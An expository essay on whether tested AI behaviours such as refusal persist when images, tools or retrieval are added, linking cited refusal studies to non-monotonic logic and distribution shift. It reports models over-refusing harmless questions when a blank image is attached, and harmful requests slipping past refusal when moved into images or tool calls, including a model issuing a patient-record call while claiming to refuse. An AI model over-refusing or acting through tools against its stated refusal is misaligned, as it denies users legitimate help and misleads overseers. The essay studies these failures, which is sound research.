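# Whether Learned Behavioural Rules Hold When a System's Input Channels Are Extended

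## Learned rules and added input channels

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, a set of harmful requests. The model refused 94% of them when it could reply only in text, but 10% when it had tools that could carry them out and an instruction to use those tools.

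The material that reached the model along with the request changed between the two measurements, but nobody retrained the model. Developers often make such changes. They give a chat model images, a company's documents or a set of tools, or they add radar to a car that steered by camera. Usually somebody tested the system before the change and found that it reliably followed some rule. Several fields bear on whether those results still apply afterwards. Logicians study conclusions that further premises can cancel. Statisticians and learning theorists study predictors applied to data unlike their training data. AI safety researchers measure how often a tested behaviour persists after the addition, mostly in language models and mostly for refusal, in which a model declines requests it was trained to treat as harmful.

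### Rules and extensions

We can treat a system as a function f from inputs x to outputs. A *rule* is a regularity in those outputs, meaning that for every x in some set A, the output f(x) falls in some set B. For refusal, A contains the harmful requests and B the replies that decline. For a driving policy, A might contain the camera frames with a pedestrian in the road, and B the commands that brake. Real systems rarely follow a rule every time, so in practice a rule is stated with the rate at which it holds. A rule describes the system's outputs, and the system need not contain it the way a program contains an if-statement.

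An *input channel* is a route by which information reaches the system, such as typed text, an image or a sensor reading. (Rodríguez and colleagues use "channel" for the whole interface, including replies.) An *extension* adds a channel, so a system that received x now receives a pair (x, z), where z is whatever the new channel carries. For testing purposes, a channel that did not exist before the extension is equivalent to one that always carried the same value, z₀. The situation before the extension is the *restricted setting*. Let f(x) be the behaviour of the original system and g(x, z) the behaviour of the extended one. If the extension leaves the system otherwise unchanged, g(x, z₀) = f(x), and tests in the restricted setting cover only the slice of g where z = z₀. For any other z, g could agree with f everywhere or nowhere without affecting those test results.

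A system's input channels can be extended in several ways. The simplest is to add a variable. In *Open-environment Machine Learning*, Zhou (2022) describes a model that monitors forest disease using signals from sensors among the trees, and whose operators add more sensors after it is deployed. Adding a modality is a bigger step. Developers connect a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into vectors, to an already trained language model, and the vectors enter the same sequence as the words. In retrieval, a search program fetches documents, such as the relevant pages of a product manual, and places them in the model's context before it answers. With tools, the context contains descriptions of functions the model may call, such as one that looks up a patient's record, and later the results of those calls.

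Systems handle z differently. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) explains that models for tabular data typically drop the new columns to keep the input at its original width. The old rule then holds trivially, because z never reaches the model. A language model has no such cut-off, so anything in its context can affect the next word.

Tools are a special case because they add outputs as well as inputs. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) report a test in which a user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to pull a patient's record without an access request. The model wrote that it could not do this, but in the same turn it issued a call for the record, including protected health information. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found the same mismatch between text and tool calls in all six models they tested. The refusal rule held in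 the text but not in the call, so the set B has to specify which outputs count. Some of the gap between the opening figures of 94% and 10% may also come from a difference in scoring, because Rodríguez and colleagues had a judge model read the chat replies, but in the tool setting they checked whether the harmful call appeared in the output.

### Four test cases

Whether a rule "still holds" also depends on what z contains, and four cases need separate tests.

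In the *empty* case, the new channel is open but carries nothing, such as a blank image or a search that returns no documents. In the *irrelevant* case, it carries content unrelated to the request, such as a holiday photograph next to a question about tax. The right output in both cases is the same as before, so the rule holds if g(x, z) = f(x) or, for a system with some randomness, if the rates stay the same. In the *relevant* case, z affects what the right output is, so the output should suit x and z together and need not match f(x). Finally, content can be *moved* from the old channel to the new one, as when the user types something neutral and the part that used to trigger the rule appears in an image. The rule then holds if the system responds as it did to the original typed request.

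Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, come close to running all four on ten vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. They took 472 harmful intents, combined them with different images and different typed requests, and had GPT-4o judge whether each response was a refusal. These are the refusal rates, in percent, for three of the ten:

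| Model | Harmful request, no image | Same, blank image | Same, unrelated photo | Same, harmful image | Neutral request, harm only in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 98.9 | 98.1 | 93.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 91.5 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 99.3 | 95.6 | 56.3 |

InternVL3.5-8B passes every test except the last, where its refusal rate falls by more than 34 points. Qwen3-VL-2B becomes stricter even in the empty case. A tester who tried only blank and unrelated images on InternVL3.5-8B would have concluded that images did not affect its refusals.

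The last column is harder to interpret, because a photograph of a harmful activity with a neutral request to list the steps for performing it is not quite equivalent to the typed request, and some of the answers counted as failures may be harmless. Putting written text in the image preserves the original request more closely. When the image displayed harmful text, InternVL3.5-8B refused 89.2% of the time, close to its rate for typed requests, so at least part of the drop in refusals seems to depend on whether the harmful content is written or pictured. The fourth column is also a weak version of the relevant case, because adding a harmful image to a request that is already harmful doesn't change the right answer.

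Li and colleagues selected requests that models refuse with high consensus in text, which leaves little room for refusals to rise. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, instead used harmless questions that sound sensitive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of these as plain text and 63% when a blank white image came with them. It refused 2% of thoroughly neutral instructions with or without the image. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, showed no real change on the sensitive-sounding questions, going from 16% to 13%.

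Both studies include Qwen3-VL-8B. Adding a blank image raised its refusal rate on Li and colleagues' harmful requests from 97.0% to 98.5%. On Zhang and colleagues' harmless but sensitive-sounding questions, a blank image raised the refusal rate by 28 to 32 percentage points in three separate runs. In this model, the rule "refuse harmful requests" therefore passes the empty test, but "refuse only harmful requests" fails because the blank image makes the model refuse more harmless questions.

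### When a change of behaviour is correct

A system that ignored z would score perfectly when z is empty or irrelevant, but it would be useless, and sometimes dangerous, when z is relevant. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a work on vision-language models, builds its data around this problem by using each picture twice. It first pairs the picture with a question that is innocent alone but harmful in combination with the picture, and the target answer is a refusal. It then pairs the same picture with an ordinary question, and the target answer is a helpful reply. For example, when asked what object the person in the picture is holding, the model should just say that it is a large knife. Some items are debatable (a question about enjoying a meal without guilt gets a refusal that cites smoking), but it is sound to treat the same words differently when the picture gives a reason to.

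New information can also be a good reason to drop a refusal. Several tools in the study by Gupta and colleagues have a field for an approval ticket, and the scoring marks a violation if the field is empty or contains a phrase that merely asserts a bypass. A system may be right to refuse a clerk's request for a restricted record in a bare chat, but right to comply when the request comes with a genuine approval. Logicians call this kind of inference non-monotonic, because an added premise can remove a conclusion.

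So we cannot count a change in behaviour as a failure without checking whether z justified it. A blank image might justify greater caution if people attach images more often in risky situations, because the presence of an attachment would then be evidence of risk. Zhang and colleagues concede that they cannot measure this correlation from outside the models, but they propose a test that does not require measuring it. If only the presence of an image matters, the response should be the same for every uninformative image.

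The models the researchers examined fail that test, because their refusal rates vary with the colour of the canvas and its size in pixels. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 54% of one set of harmless questions as plain text, and 73%, 76% and 86% with three blank canvases of increasing size. A larger image makes the input longer, so the researchers also padded the text with filler of matching length. Refusal stayed between 47% and 54%, which rules out length as the cause. The extra caution has some value, since the same blank canvas also lowered the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests by 5 to 18 points, but it is hard to defend as a judgement about risk when it grows with the number of white pixels.

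### How a language model comes to refuse

Training explains much of why refusal might depend on the channel. In the first stage, pretraining, developers train a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably refuse requests. Developers then train it on requests paired with the answers they want, including refusals. Next, people or another model compare two answers to the same request, and further training makes answers like the preferred one more probable. The best-known form of this last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

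*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a refusal-training experiment that used only 80 harmful requests, each paired with a plain-text refusal, and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. In some models the refusals carried over to tool calls, and in others the same training damaged tool use in general.

Gupta and colleagues point out that refusal is trained and tested overwhelmingly in text. A training example rewards the model for declining a typed request x with no z. Such examples fit both "decline harmful requests" and "decline harmful requests that arrive as typed text and call for a typed answer", so the training data do not determine which rule the model learns. Four of the ten models in the study by Li and colleagues were multimodal from the start, according to their developers, and these too refused less when the harm was only in the picture, by about 5 points in Gemma-4-31B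 and by 69 in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Adding images late in a model's development therefore seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Several studies look for the cause in the network's *activations*. A network's weights are the numbers that training fixes, and they are the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input, and they form a long vector for each token at each layer. Li and colleagues write aₙ(x) for the activation of a single unit n on input x, which they read at the last token before the reply begins. Because the activations at each position can depend on earlier positions, an image or a tool description changes the activations at that token even if the typed request stays the same.

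Researchers often reduce these vectors to one number. They average the activations over two groups of inputs, giving means μ₁ and μ₀, and take the unit vector that points from one to the other:

r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

Projecting a new activation vector onto r then measures how far it lies towards the first group. Gupta and colleagues contrast harmful with harmless requests and call the result a *refusal direction*. Rodríguez and colleagues call that a *harm direction* and reserve *refusal direction* for the contrast between harmful requests that the model refused and those that it carried out. The distinction matters because the model may comply with a request that its activations mark as harmful.

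### Covariate shift and concept shift

Statisticians call the mismatch between training and use *distribution shift*. Training examples come from a joint distribution P(x, y), where y is the correct output for input x. This distribution is the product of P(x), how often each input occurs, and P(y | x), how outputs depend on inputs, and either factor can change between training and use.

In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night. In *concept shift*, P(y | x) itself changes. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates this with soft drinks, since the right name for the same drink depends on where in the United States the speaker is. The chapter also explains why some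 assumption about the shift is unavoidable. If every cat became a "dog" overnight and every dog a "cat", with the pictures unchanged, nothing in the inputs would reveal the change, and no learner could prepare for it.

Which kind of shift has occurred depends on which variables the system receives. Go back to the forest monitor, and suppose that it has only leaf colour to work with. In summer, say, 60% of trees with yellow leaves are diseased, and in autumn 5%, because healthy trees turn yellow too. With z for the season,

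P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x).

If half of the yellow readings come from autumn, the share of diseased trees among them drops from 60% to 32.5%. For a monitor that doesn't receive the date, this is concept shift, because the same reading now implies a different probability of disease. If the monitor also receives the date, P(y | x, z) is unchanged and only the mix of dates differs, which is covariate shift, the milder problem. *When Shift Happens* (2025) treats the general case, in which a change in one unobserved variable can produce several types of shift at once. In its regression experiments, adding a variable that carried information about the unobserved one improved predictions under shift, which is an argument for adding channels.

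It works only if the training data vary in z. If the monitor learned from summer readings alone, the date was constant in training, and the data included no autumn dates. Chen and Xia (2026) explain in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that when new inputs lie outside the range of the old ones, there is no definite answer to how far the input-output relation has shifted. This is because a probability distribution determines P(y | x) only for inputs to which it gives some weight. For other inputs, any values of P(y | x) are consistent with the distribution.

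An extension puts a system in this position because every earlier input had z = z₀. The usual correction for covariate shift also fails, because it reweights each training example by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in training, and that ratio is infinite for an input that never occurred in training. To remedy this, Chen and Xia match new inputs with old ones, mostly near neighbours, and compare the correct outputs within each pair. This gives a definite number again, but it requires a distance between inputs, so somebody has to decide how far a question with a photograph is from the same question without one.

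## Why new information can cancel a conclusion

A forester who sees yellow leaves may conclude that the tree is probably diseased, and should give up that conclusion on remembering that it is October. Classical logic, the logic of mathematical proof, doesn't allow such a retraction because it is *monotonic*. If a conclusion φ follows from a set of premises Σ, it still follows when we add any further premises Σ′:

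if Σ ⊢ φ, then Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊢ φ.

In classical logic, a conclusion φ follows from a set of premises Σ exactly when φ is true in every possible situation in which all the premises are true. Adding a premise can rule out some of these situations, but φ stays true in the rest. Even a premise that contradicts the others can't cancel φ, because no situations are left and every statement then counts as a consequence.

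When a rule has exceptions, new information can cancel a conclusion without disproving any premise. In the standard example, we know that birds usually fly and that Tweety is a bird, so we conclude that Tweety flies. We drop that conclusion when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (1990), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, point out that the new information gives us no reason to doubt that Tweety is a bird or that most birds fly. A classical logician could write the exceptions into the rule ("birds that are not penguins, kiwis or ostriches fly"), but would then have to rule out each of them before concluding that Tweety flies.

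New information can cancel a conclusion without supporting the opposite one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives the example of an object that looks red, but that we then notice is lit by a red lamp. The lamp isn't evidence that the object is some other colour, but it removes our reason for thinking the object is red. A sensor that detects fog on a camera lens should have the same effect on conclusions drawn from the camera's pictures.

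### Default logic and circumscription

In the late 1970s several computer scientists began to design logics that permit such retractions. One of them was Raymond Reiter. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, proposed that we regard default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may modify or reject. A default rule in his logic has the form

(γ : θ) / τ

and means that if we know γ, and θ is consistent with everything we believe, we may conclude τ. For birds, the rule is

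(Tweety is a bird : Tweety flies) / Tweety flies.

Suppose we know that Tweety is a bird and that penguins never fly. The first part of the default rule is satisfied, and "Tweety flies" is consistent with what we know, so we add it to our beliefs. Then we learn that Tweety is a penguin. It now follows classically that Tweety does not fly, so the consistency check fails and the rule, though unchanged, no longer applies. The logic is non-monotonic because this check depends on all our beliefs, so any new belief might block the rule.

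The result is less clear if the statement about penguins is also a default ("penguins usually don't fly"). Either default can then apply and block the other, which leaves two acceptable sets of beliefs, one in which Tweety flies and one in which he does not. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what the two sets have in common and so draws no conclusion about whether Tweety flies. To get the usual answer, that he does not, we have to add a ranking that puts the penguin default first because it is more specific.

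John McCarthy's *circumscription*, from 1980, uses a predicate for exceptions instead. We write the rule as "all birds that are not abnormal fly" and assume that as few things are abnormal as the facts allow. If A(P) is a statement about the predicate P, here "abnormal", circumscription replaces it with

A(P) ∧ ¬∃Q [A(Q) ∧ Q < P],

where Q < P means that P applies to everything to which Q applies and to at least one thing more (Q may apply to nothing at all). The formula therefore states that P satisfies A and that no narrower predicate does. (In examples like this one, logicians let the set of things that fly vary while they minimise abnormality.) If we know only that Tweety is a bird, nothing needs to be abnormal, so Tweety flies. If we add that he is a penguin and that penguins do not fly, he has to be abnormal, and the conclusion disappears.

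Both methods draw conclusions from a lack of information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a travel agent who finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk in a database and tells the client there is none. The answer is reasonable if the database is complete. If the agent gets access to a second database, the answer may prove wrong even though every entry in the first was correct.

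### If A, normally B

Kraus and colleagues asked which principles every reasonable system of this kind should satisfy, rather than proposing another one. Their basic statement is "if A, normally B", written here as A ↝ B. To give it a meaning, they order possible states of the world by how normal they are. The statement holds if B is true in all the most normal states where A is true. In the most normal states with a bird, the bird flies. The most normal states with a penguin are less normal than these, and in them the penguin does not fly. Adding a premise can therefore change a conclusion, because it can change which states we have to check.

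*System P* (for "preferential") consists of six rules:

| Rule | Form |
|---|---|
| Reflexivity | A ↝ A |
| Left logical equivalence | If A ↝ B, and A and A′ are logically equivalent, then A′ ↝ B |
| Right weakening | If A ↝ B, and B logically implies B′, then A ↝ B′ |
| Or | If A ↝ B and A′ ↝ B, then (A or A′) ↝ B |
| Cut | If A ↝ C and (A and C) ↝ B, then A ↝ B |
| Cautious monotony | If A ↝ B and A ↝ C, then (A and C) ↝ B |

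Kraus and colleagues prove that these rules hold for every such ordering of states, and that any collection of conditionals that satisfies them comes from some such ordering. They leave out two familiar rules because each would bring back full monotonicity. Transitivity would let us infer "penguins normally fly" from "penguins are birds" and "birds normally fly". Contraposition would let us infer "if not B, normally not A" from "if A, normally B".

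Under cautious monotony, if we already expect C given A, then learning C should not make us give up any other conclusion we drew from A. Suppose we expect rain tonight and also expect a horse called Fireball to win tomorrow's race. When it does rain, we should still expect Fireball to win. Together with cut, the rule implies that A and "A and C" have exactly the same normal consequences in such cases, so learning C doesn't add any conclusions either.

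The same rule handles the penguin case without an extra ranking. If penguins are normally birds and penguins normally don't fly, then something that is both a penguin and a bird normally doesn't fly. The opposite conclusion doesn't follow, because we could add "penguin" to "birds normally fly" only if birds were normally penguins.

In Reiter's logic, confirming something we already believe can make us give up another conclusion, which violates cautious monotony. For example, one default might let us conclude p whenever p is consistent with our beliefs, and a second might let us conclude not-p from "p or q", provided that not-p is consistent with our beliefs. If we start with no facts, only the first default can apply. We conclude p, and therefore "p or q", but the second default is blocked because we already believe p. If we then learn "p or q" as a fact, the second default can apply before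 the first, so a sceptical reasoner has to give up p.

### Rational monotony

Most new information is neither expected nor ruled out, and System P doesn't guarantee that a conclusion survives it, even when it is irrelevant. Suppose all we know is that Quakers are normally pacifists, and we meet a Quaker who is a factory worker. Nothing suggests that the job matters, but in System P we can't conclude that this Quaker is a pacifist. System P lets us conclude only what holds in every ordering of states consistent with what we know, and some of those orderings make Quaker factory workers exceptional.

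*Rational monotony* fills this gap:

if A ↝ B, and it is not the case that A ↝ not-C, then (A and C) ↝ B.

We keep a conclusion B when we learn C, unless we normally expected C to be false. Lehmann and Magidor (1992) argue in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* that every reasonable system should satisfy this rule. They consider its most attractive feature that only information we had reason to expect to be false can make us retract a conclusion.

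To apply the rule, we have to know whether we expect C to be false, but a list of conditionals often contains nothing about C. Lehmann and Magidor's solution is *rational closure*, which treats every statement as normal to the greatest degree the list allows. "Quaker and factory worker" then counts as fully normal, so the conclusion about pacifism stands. *On Rational Entailment for Propositional Typicality Logic* (2018) describes rational closure as the basic form of inference from such lists, though not the only acceptable one. Its drawback is that it blocks too many conclusions about exceptional cases. Once penguins count as exceptional birds because they don't fly, we can no longer conclude that they have wings, even though not flying is no reason to doubt it.

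The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls rational monotony controversial and cites a counterexample by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. In his example, we first believe that Verdi was Italian and that Bizet and Satie were French. A reliable source then tells us that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots. We no longer know the nationality of either, but we still believe that Satie was French. We also have no reason to deny that Verdi and Satie were compatriots, since all three may have been French. Under rational monotony, we should still believe that Satie was French if we then learn that he and Verdi were compatriots. Stalnaker objects that all three could just as well have been Italian.

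One can reply that if all three were French, only one of our original beliefs was wrong, whereas if all three were Italian, two were. Someone who considers the three beliefs equally reliable and independent should therefore still bet on French. The objection works for someone who is not prepared to compare the two possibilities. The disagreement is over whether a person must be able to compare them, because rational monotony holds exactly when every state can be placed in a ranking by levels of normality. A person whose views are too incomplete for such a ranking can violate the rule without making an obvious mistake. Logicians who find the requirement too strong have studied weaker ones, such as disjunctive rationality, which requires only that whatever normally follows from "A or A′" normally follows from at least one of the two.

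A second objection draws on work by John Pollock and others, who rejected the corresponding principle for conditionals such as "if it were raining, the match would be off". Lehmann and Magidor reply that the objections do not carry over to their conditionals. The truth of a "would" conditional depends on how things actually are, whereas "birds normally fly" is meant to describe what it is sensible to conclude from given information, however things actually are.

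The best argument for the rule is an example about a party. Suppose we believe the party will normally be great, but seriously doubt that it will be great if Peter comes. Kraus and colleagues argue that we must then expect Peter to stay away. If there were a real chance that he would come and spoil the party, we could not have been so confident that it would be great. Probability theory makes this argument exact.

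### A bound on the failure rate

Let P(not-B | A) be the rate at which a rule "if A, then B" fails. For refusal, A means that the request is harmful and B that the model declines it. Let C be some further condition, such as the presence of an image. The definition of conditional probability gives

P(not-B | A and C) = P(not-B and A and C) / P(A and C).

The cases in which not-B, A and C all hold are among those in which not-B and A hold, so we can only increase the numerator if we drop C from it:

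P(not-B | A and C) ≤ P(not-B and A) / P(A and C).

Dividing the numerator and the denominator by P(A) gives

**P(not-B | A and C) ≤ P(not-B | A) / P(C | A).**

Lehmann and Magidor use this inequality to prove that a certain kind of probability model satisfies rational monotony. It is equally useful with ordinary numbers. Suppose that a rule fails in 1% of A-cases, so that 10,000 cases include 100 failures. The worst possibility is that as many of these as possible occurred when C was true:

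| Share of A-cases in which C is true | Number of such cases | Most failures they can include | Highest possible failure rate given C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,900 | 100 | 1.01% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| 2% | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 0% | 0 | none | no constraint |

If C is true in 20% of cases, the failure rate given C is at most 5%. It may be much lower, and if C is irrelevant it stays at 1%. If C is true in only 0.5% of cases, the formula gives a bound of 0.01 / 0.005 = 200%, so the rule could fail every time C is true and still succeed in 99% of all cases. The bound is informative only if C is more common than failure.

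If C never occurred, P(C | A) is zero and we cannot divide by it, so the record puts no limit on the failure rate given C. This is true of any input absent from training, including one from a newly added channel. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's 94% refusal rate in text put no limit on how often it would refuse once it had tools. Even if some of those tests had included tools, the 6% failure rate would have limited the failure rate with tools only if more than 6% of the tests had included them. For some channels, even setting P(C | A) to zero assumes too much, because the earlier description of the cases may have had no way to express C.

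Under this bound, the two monotony rules differ in how much the failure rate can grow. Cautious monotony requires C to be nearly certain given A, so we divide by a number close to 1 and the failure rate hardly changes. In the first row of the table, it rises from 1% to 1.01%. Rational monotony only requires that the probability of C given A not be negligible. The failure rate may then grow by a factor of 1 / P(C | A), which is 5 if C is true in 20% of the cases where A is true and 50 if it is true in 2% of them. A rule that fails very rarely can stay reliable after such an increase, but one that fails 6% of the time often can't.

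### Near-certainty and fixed thresholds

We might therefore interpret "if A, normally B" as "P(B | A) is very high". The philosopher Ernest Adams and later the computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out a version in which "very high" means arbitrarily close to 1. In this version, a conclusion follows from a set of conditionals if we can bring its probability as close to 1 as we like by making the probabilities of the premises close enough to 1. The valid inferences are exactly those of System P.

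Rational closure's conclusion about the Quaker factory worker fails the test. However close to 1 we set the probability that a Quaker is a pacifist, factory workers could be even rarer among Quakers than non-pacifists are, so all the factory workers could be non-pacifists. The 0.5% row of the table shows the same situation.

Lehmann and Magidor also consider a single probability distribution that may contain *infinitesimals*, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every positive ordinary number. They count A ↝ B as true if P(not-B | A) is zero or infinitesimal. An infinitesimal divided by an ordinary positive number is still infinitesimal, so by the bound the failure rate given C remains infinitesimal unless P(C | A) is infinitesimal too. But then we would already expect C to be false, and rational monotony would not apply. Every such distribution therefore satisfies rational monotony.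 They take this as support for the rule, and it is good support for a reasoner with one definite distribution. It is weaker support for a reasoner who has no idea how probable C is, and Stalnaker's example relies on a similar indecision.

A fixed threshold, such as accepting B when P(B | A) is at least 99%, satisfies neither version of monotony. Its best-known problem is the *lottery paradox*, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% probability of losing. At a threshold of 99%, we accept for each ticket that it will lose. Together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, but we know that one will. System P lets us combine accepted conclusions like this, so a fixed threshold can't satisfy all of its rules.

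The lottery also breaks cautious monotony. Suppose we check the tickets in numerical order and the first 900 have all lost. Each of the 100 tickets left has a 99% probability of losing, so we still accept that tickets 901 and 1,000 will both lose. We check ticket 901, and it has lost. With 99 tickets left, the probability that ticket 1,000 will lose falls to 98/99, or about 98.99%, so we have to give up a conclusion because something we expected turned out to be true. If the next 98 tickets lose as well, ticket 1,000 is certain to win.

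The paradox does not arise with infinitesimals, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning is not infinitesimal, so we never accept that a particular ticket will lose. Thresholds can also work for special distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes *big-stepped* probabilities, in which each possibility is more probable than all the less probable ones combined. Under this condition, even a threshold of one half satisfies System P. A lottery is about as far from this condition as a distribution can be, because every ticket has the same chance of winning.

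Test results for AI systems are ordinary frequencies, and nothing guarantees that they have big steps, meaning that each outcome is more frequent than all the rarer ones combined. A tester who finds that a rule holds 99% of the time therefore can't assume it will still hold as each unsurprising fact is added. The tester has to calculate how much reliability the rule could lose with each fact, because small losses can add up until none is left.

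## When the vocabulary itself grows

A forester who remembers that it is October learns something she could already have put into words. A monitor whose only input is leaf colour has no way to represent the date. When its operators connect a calendar, it can distinguish dates for the first time.

The usual rule for learning a fact covers only the forester's case. When we learn A, we replace the probability of every other statement B with P(B | A). Steele and Stefánsson point out in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that this works only if we had already considered A, since otherwise P(B | A) has no value. A new distinction changes which statements have probabilities.

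### Conservative extensions

Logicians have an exact notion of new vocabulary that leaves the old conclusions alone. Let T be a theory in a language L, and let T′ contain T and perhaps further statements in a larger language. T′ is a *conservative extension* of T if, for every statement φ in the old language L,

T′ ⊢ φ if and only if T ⊢ φ.

In classical logic, adding axioms never removes conclusions, so the definition of a conservative extension only has to exclude new conclusions in the old vocabulary. The standard example is adding words by defining them. If we add the words "red", "blue" and "green" to a theory that has only the word "colourful", and stipulate that a thing is colourful exactly when it is red, blue or green, we can't prove anything new about colourful things in the old words. If we add the word "penguin" to a theory of birds, and stipulate that penguins exist, are birds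 and can't fly, the extension is usually not conservative, because it implies that some birds can't fly, which we could already say in the old words.

This guarantee covers proofs, but most useful conclusions go beyond what we can prove. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, study procedures that infer other probabilities from premises such as "at least 90% of birds fly". We can't deduce from this premise how many red birds fly, because red birds could all be among the other 10%. A more useful procedure would assume that colour makes no difference.

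Halpern and Koller call a procedure *robust* if conservative extensions never change its conclusions in the old vocabulary. They prove, under mild assumptions, that a robust procedure can conclude little beyond what its premises logically imply. If the premises guarantee only that a probability lies between 0.2 and 0.9, the procedure can at most rule out the two endpoints. Any procedure that narrows the range further must therefore give a different answer after some conservative extension. The theorem is about formal procedures, not trained networks, but a network must also draw conclusions that its data don't logically imply if it is to be useful.

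### Rules that share no symbols

To protect default conclusions such as "this bird flies", we need a stronger condition. One candidate is *syntax splitting*, an idea that Rohit Parikh introduced in 1999 for the revision of beliefs. A set of rules splits if we can sort its symbols into two groups so that no rule uses symbols from both. Haldimann and Beierle (2022), in *Inference with System W Satisfies Syntax Splitting*, use an example with four rules:

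- Birds normally fly.
- Penguins are normally birds.
- Penguins normally don't fly.
- Dark objects are normally not visible at night.

The first three rules use only "bird", "penguin" and "fly", and the fourth uses only "dark" and "visible at night".

In 2020 Kern-Isberner, Beierle and Brewka proposed two postulates for sets of rules that split. Suppose A and B use only symbols from one group.

- *Relevance* (Rel): A ↝ B follows from the whole set of rules exactly when it follows from that group's rules alone.
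- *Independence* (Ind): if D is a consistent statement in the other group's symbols, A ↝ B follows exactly when (A and D) ↝ B does.

Let A be "it is a bird" and B be "it flies". Relevance concerns extra rules, so we can add the rule about dark objects and still conclude that a bird flies. Independence concerns extra facts, so we can reach the same conclusion after also learning that this particular bird is dark. This makes independence the logical counterpart of the test with irrelevant content in the new channel.

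System P fails independence even in this easy example, for the same reason that we can't use it to conclude that a Quaker factory worker is a pacifist. *System Z*, which Judea Pearl proposed in 1990, gives the same answers as rational closure, including the right answer about the bird. It sorts the rules into levels. A rule belongs to level 0 if some possible state confirms it and breaks no rule. A flying bird that isn't a penguin confirms the first rule, and a dark stone that nobody can see at night confirms the fourth. We then set these rules aside and repeat the test on the rest, which puts both penguin rules at level 1. A state that breaks no rule has rank 0, and any other state has a rank one higher than the highest level among the rules it breaks. Lower ranks are more normal.

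A dark bird that flies and can't be seen at night has rank 0. A dark bird that doesn't fly has at least rank 1, so System Z concludes that the dark bird flies. Now suppose that we have a dark object and learn that it is a penguin. We should still expect that it isn't visible at night, since no rule connects penguins with visibility. These are the possible states in which the penguin is a bird:

| State of the dark penguin | Rules it breaks | Rank in System Z |
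|---|---|---|
| Doesn't fly, not visible | Birds fly | 1 |
| Doesn't fly, visible | Birds fly; dark objects are not visible | 1 |
| Flies, not visible | Penguins don't fly | 2 |
| Flies, visible | Penguins don't fly; dark objects are not visible | 2 |

The first two states tie, so System Z supports no conclusion about visibility. A state's rank depends only on the highest level at which it breaks a rule, so a second violation at that level makes no difference. For the same reason, rational closure does not imply that penguins have wings, a failure logicians call the *drowning problem*.

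Two other systems avoid the tie because they keep track of every broken rule. A *c-representation* gives each rule a penalty and ranks a state by the sum of the penalties for the rules it breaks. *System W* keeps the levels but compares two states at the highest level where they break different rules. The more normal state is the one that breaks only some of the rules the other breaks there. The first state in the table breaks one of the two rules that the second breaks, so it is more normal in both systems, and we can conclude that the dark penguin isn't visible at night. Haldimann and Beierle prove that System W satisfies both postulates for every set of rules that splits, and cite the same result for inference from c-representations.

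In these two systems, an old rule is certain to hold when we add new vocabulary if no rule links the old symbols with the new ones. If we add the rule "dark birds normally don't fly", we lose that guarantee. Other conclusions about birds may well still hold, but we have to check them one by one.

Whether a rule links two symbols can depend on how we choose the symbols. *Model Transformations for Ranking Functions and Total Preorders* (Haldimann and Beierle, 2022) describes a computer with two programs. Normally both have internet access or neither does, but an odd firewall setting occasionally lets only one of them through. If our symbols are "the first program has access" and "the second program has access", a rule links them. We could replace the second symbol with "the odd firewall setting is in place". The same four situations are possible, but the only rule is now that the odd setting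 is normally absent. That rule doesn't mention the first program, so nothing links the two symbols. A trained network has no list of rules whose symbols we could compare, so developers usually have to test whether a new channel affects an old rule.

### Probabilities that depend on the language

Suppose we know nothing about the colour of a ball. If we distinguish only "red" and "not red" and treat the two as equally probable, the probability of red is 1/2. If we split "not red" into "blue" and "green" and treat all three colours as equally probable, the probability of red falls to 1/3, although we have learned nothing about the ball.

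Halpern and Koller give similar examples for *maximum entropy*, a more general method. Among the probability distributions μ that fit the premises, it picks the one that is most evenly spread, in the sense that

H(μ) = −Σₓ μ(x) log μ(x)

is as large as possible. If "colourful" is the only symbol, an object is colourful with probability 1/2. If "red", "blue" and "green" are separate symbols and an object may have several colours at once, there are eight combinations. Seven of them include at least one colour, so the probability is 7/8.

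In another of their examples, we know only that half of all birds fly. The symbols "bird" and "fly" give four equally probable combinations, two of which include "bird", so the probability that something is a bird is 1/2. The symbols "bird" and "flying bird" give only three, because a flying bird has to be a bird, and the probability becomes 2/3.

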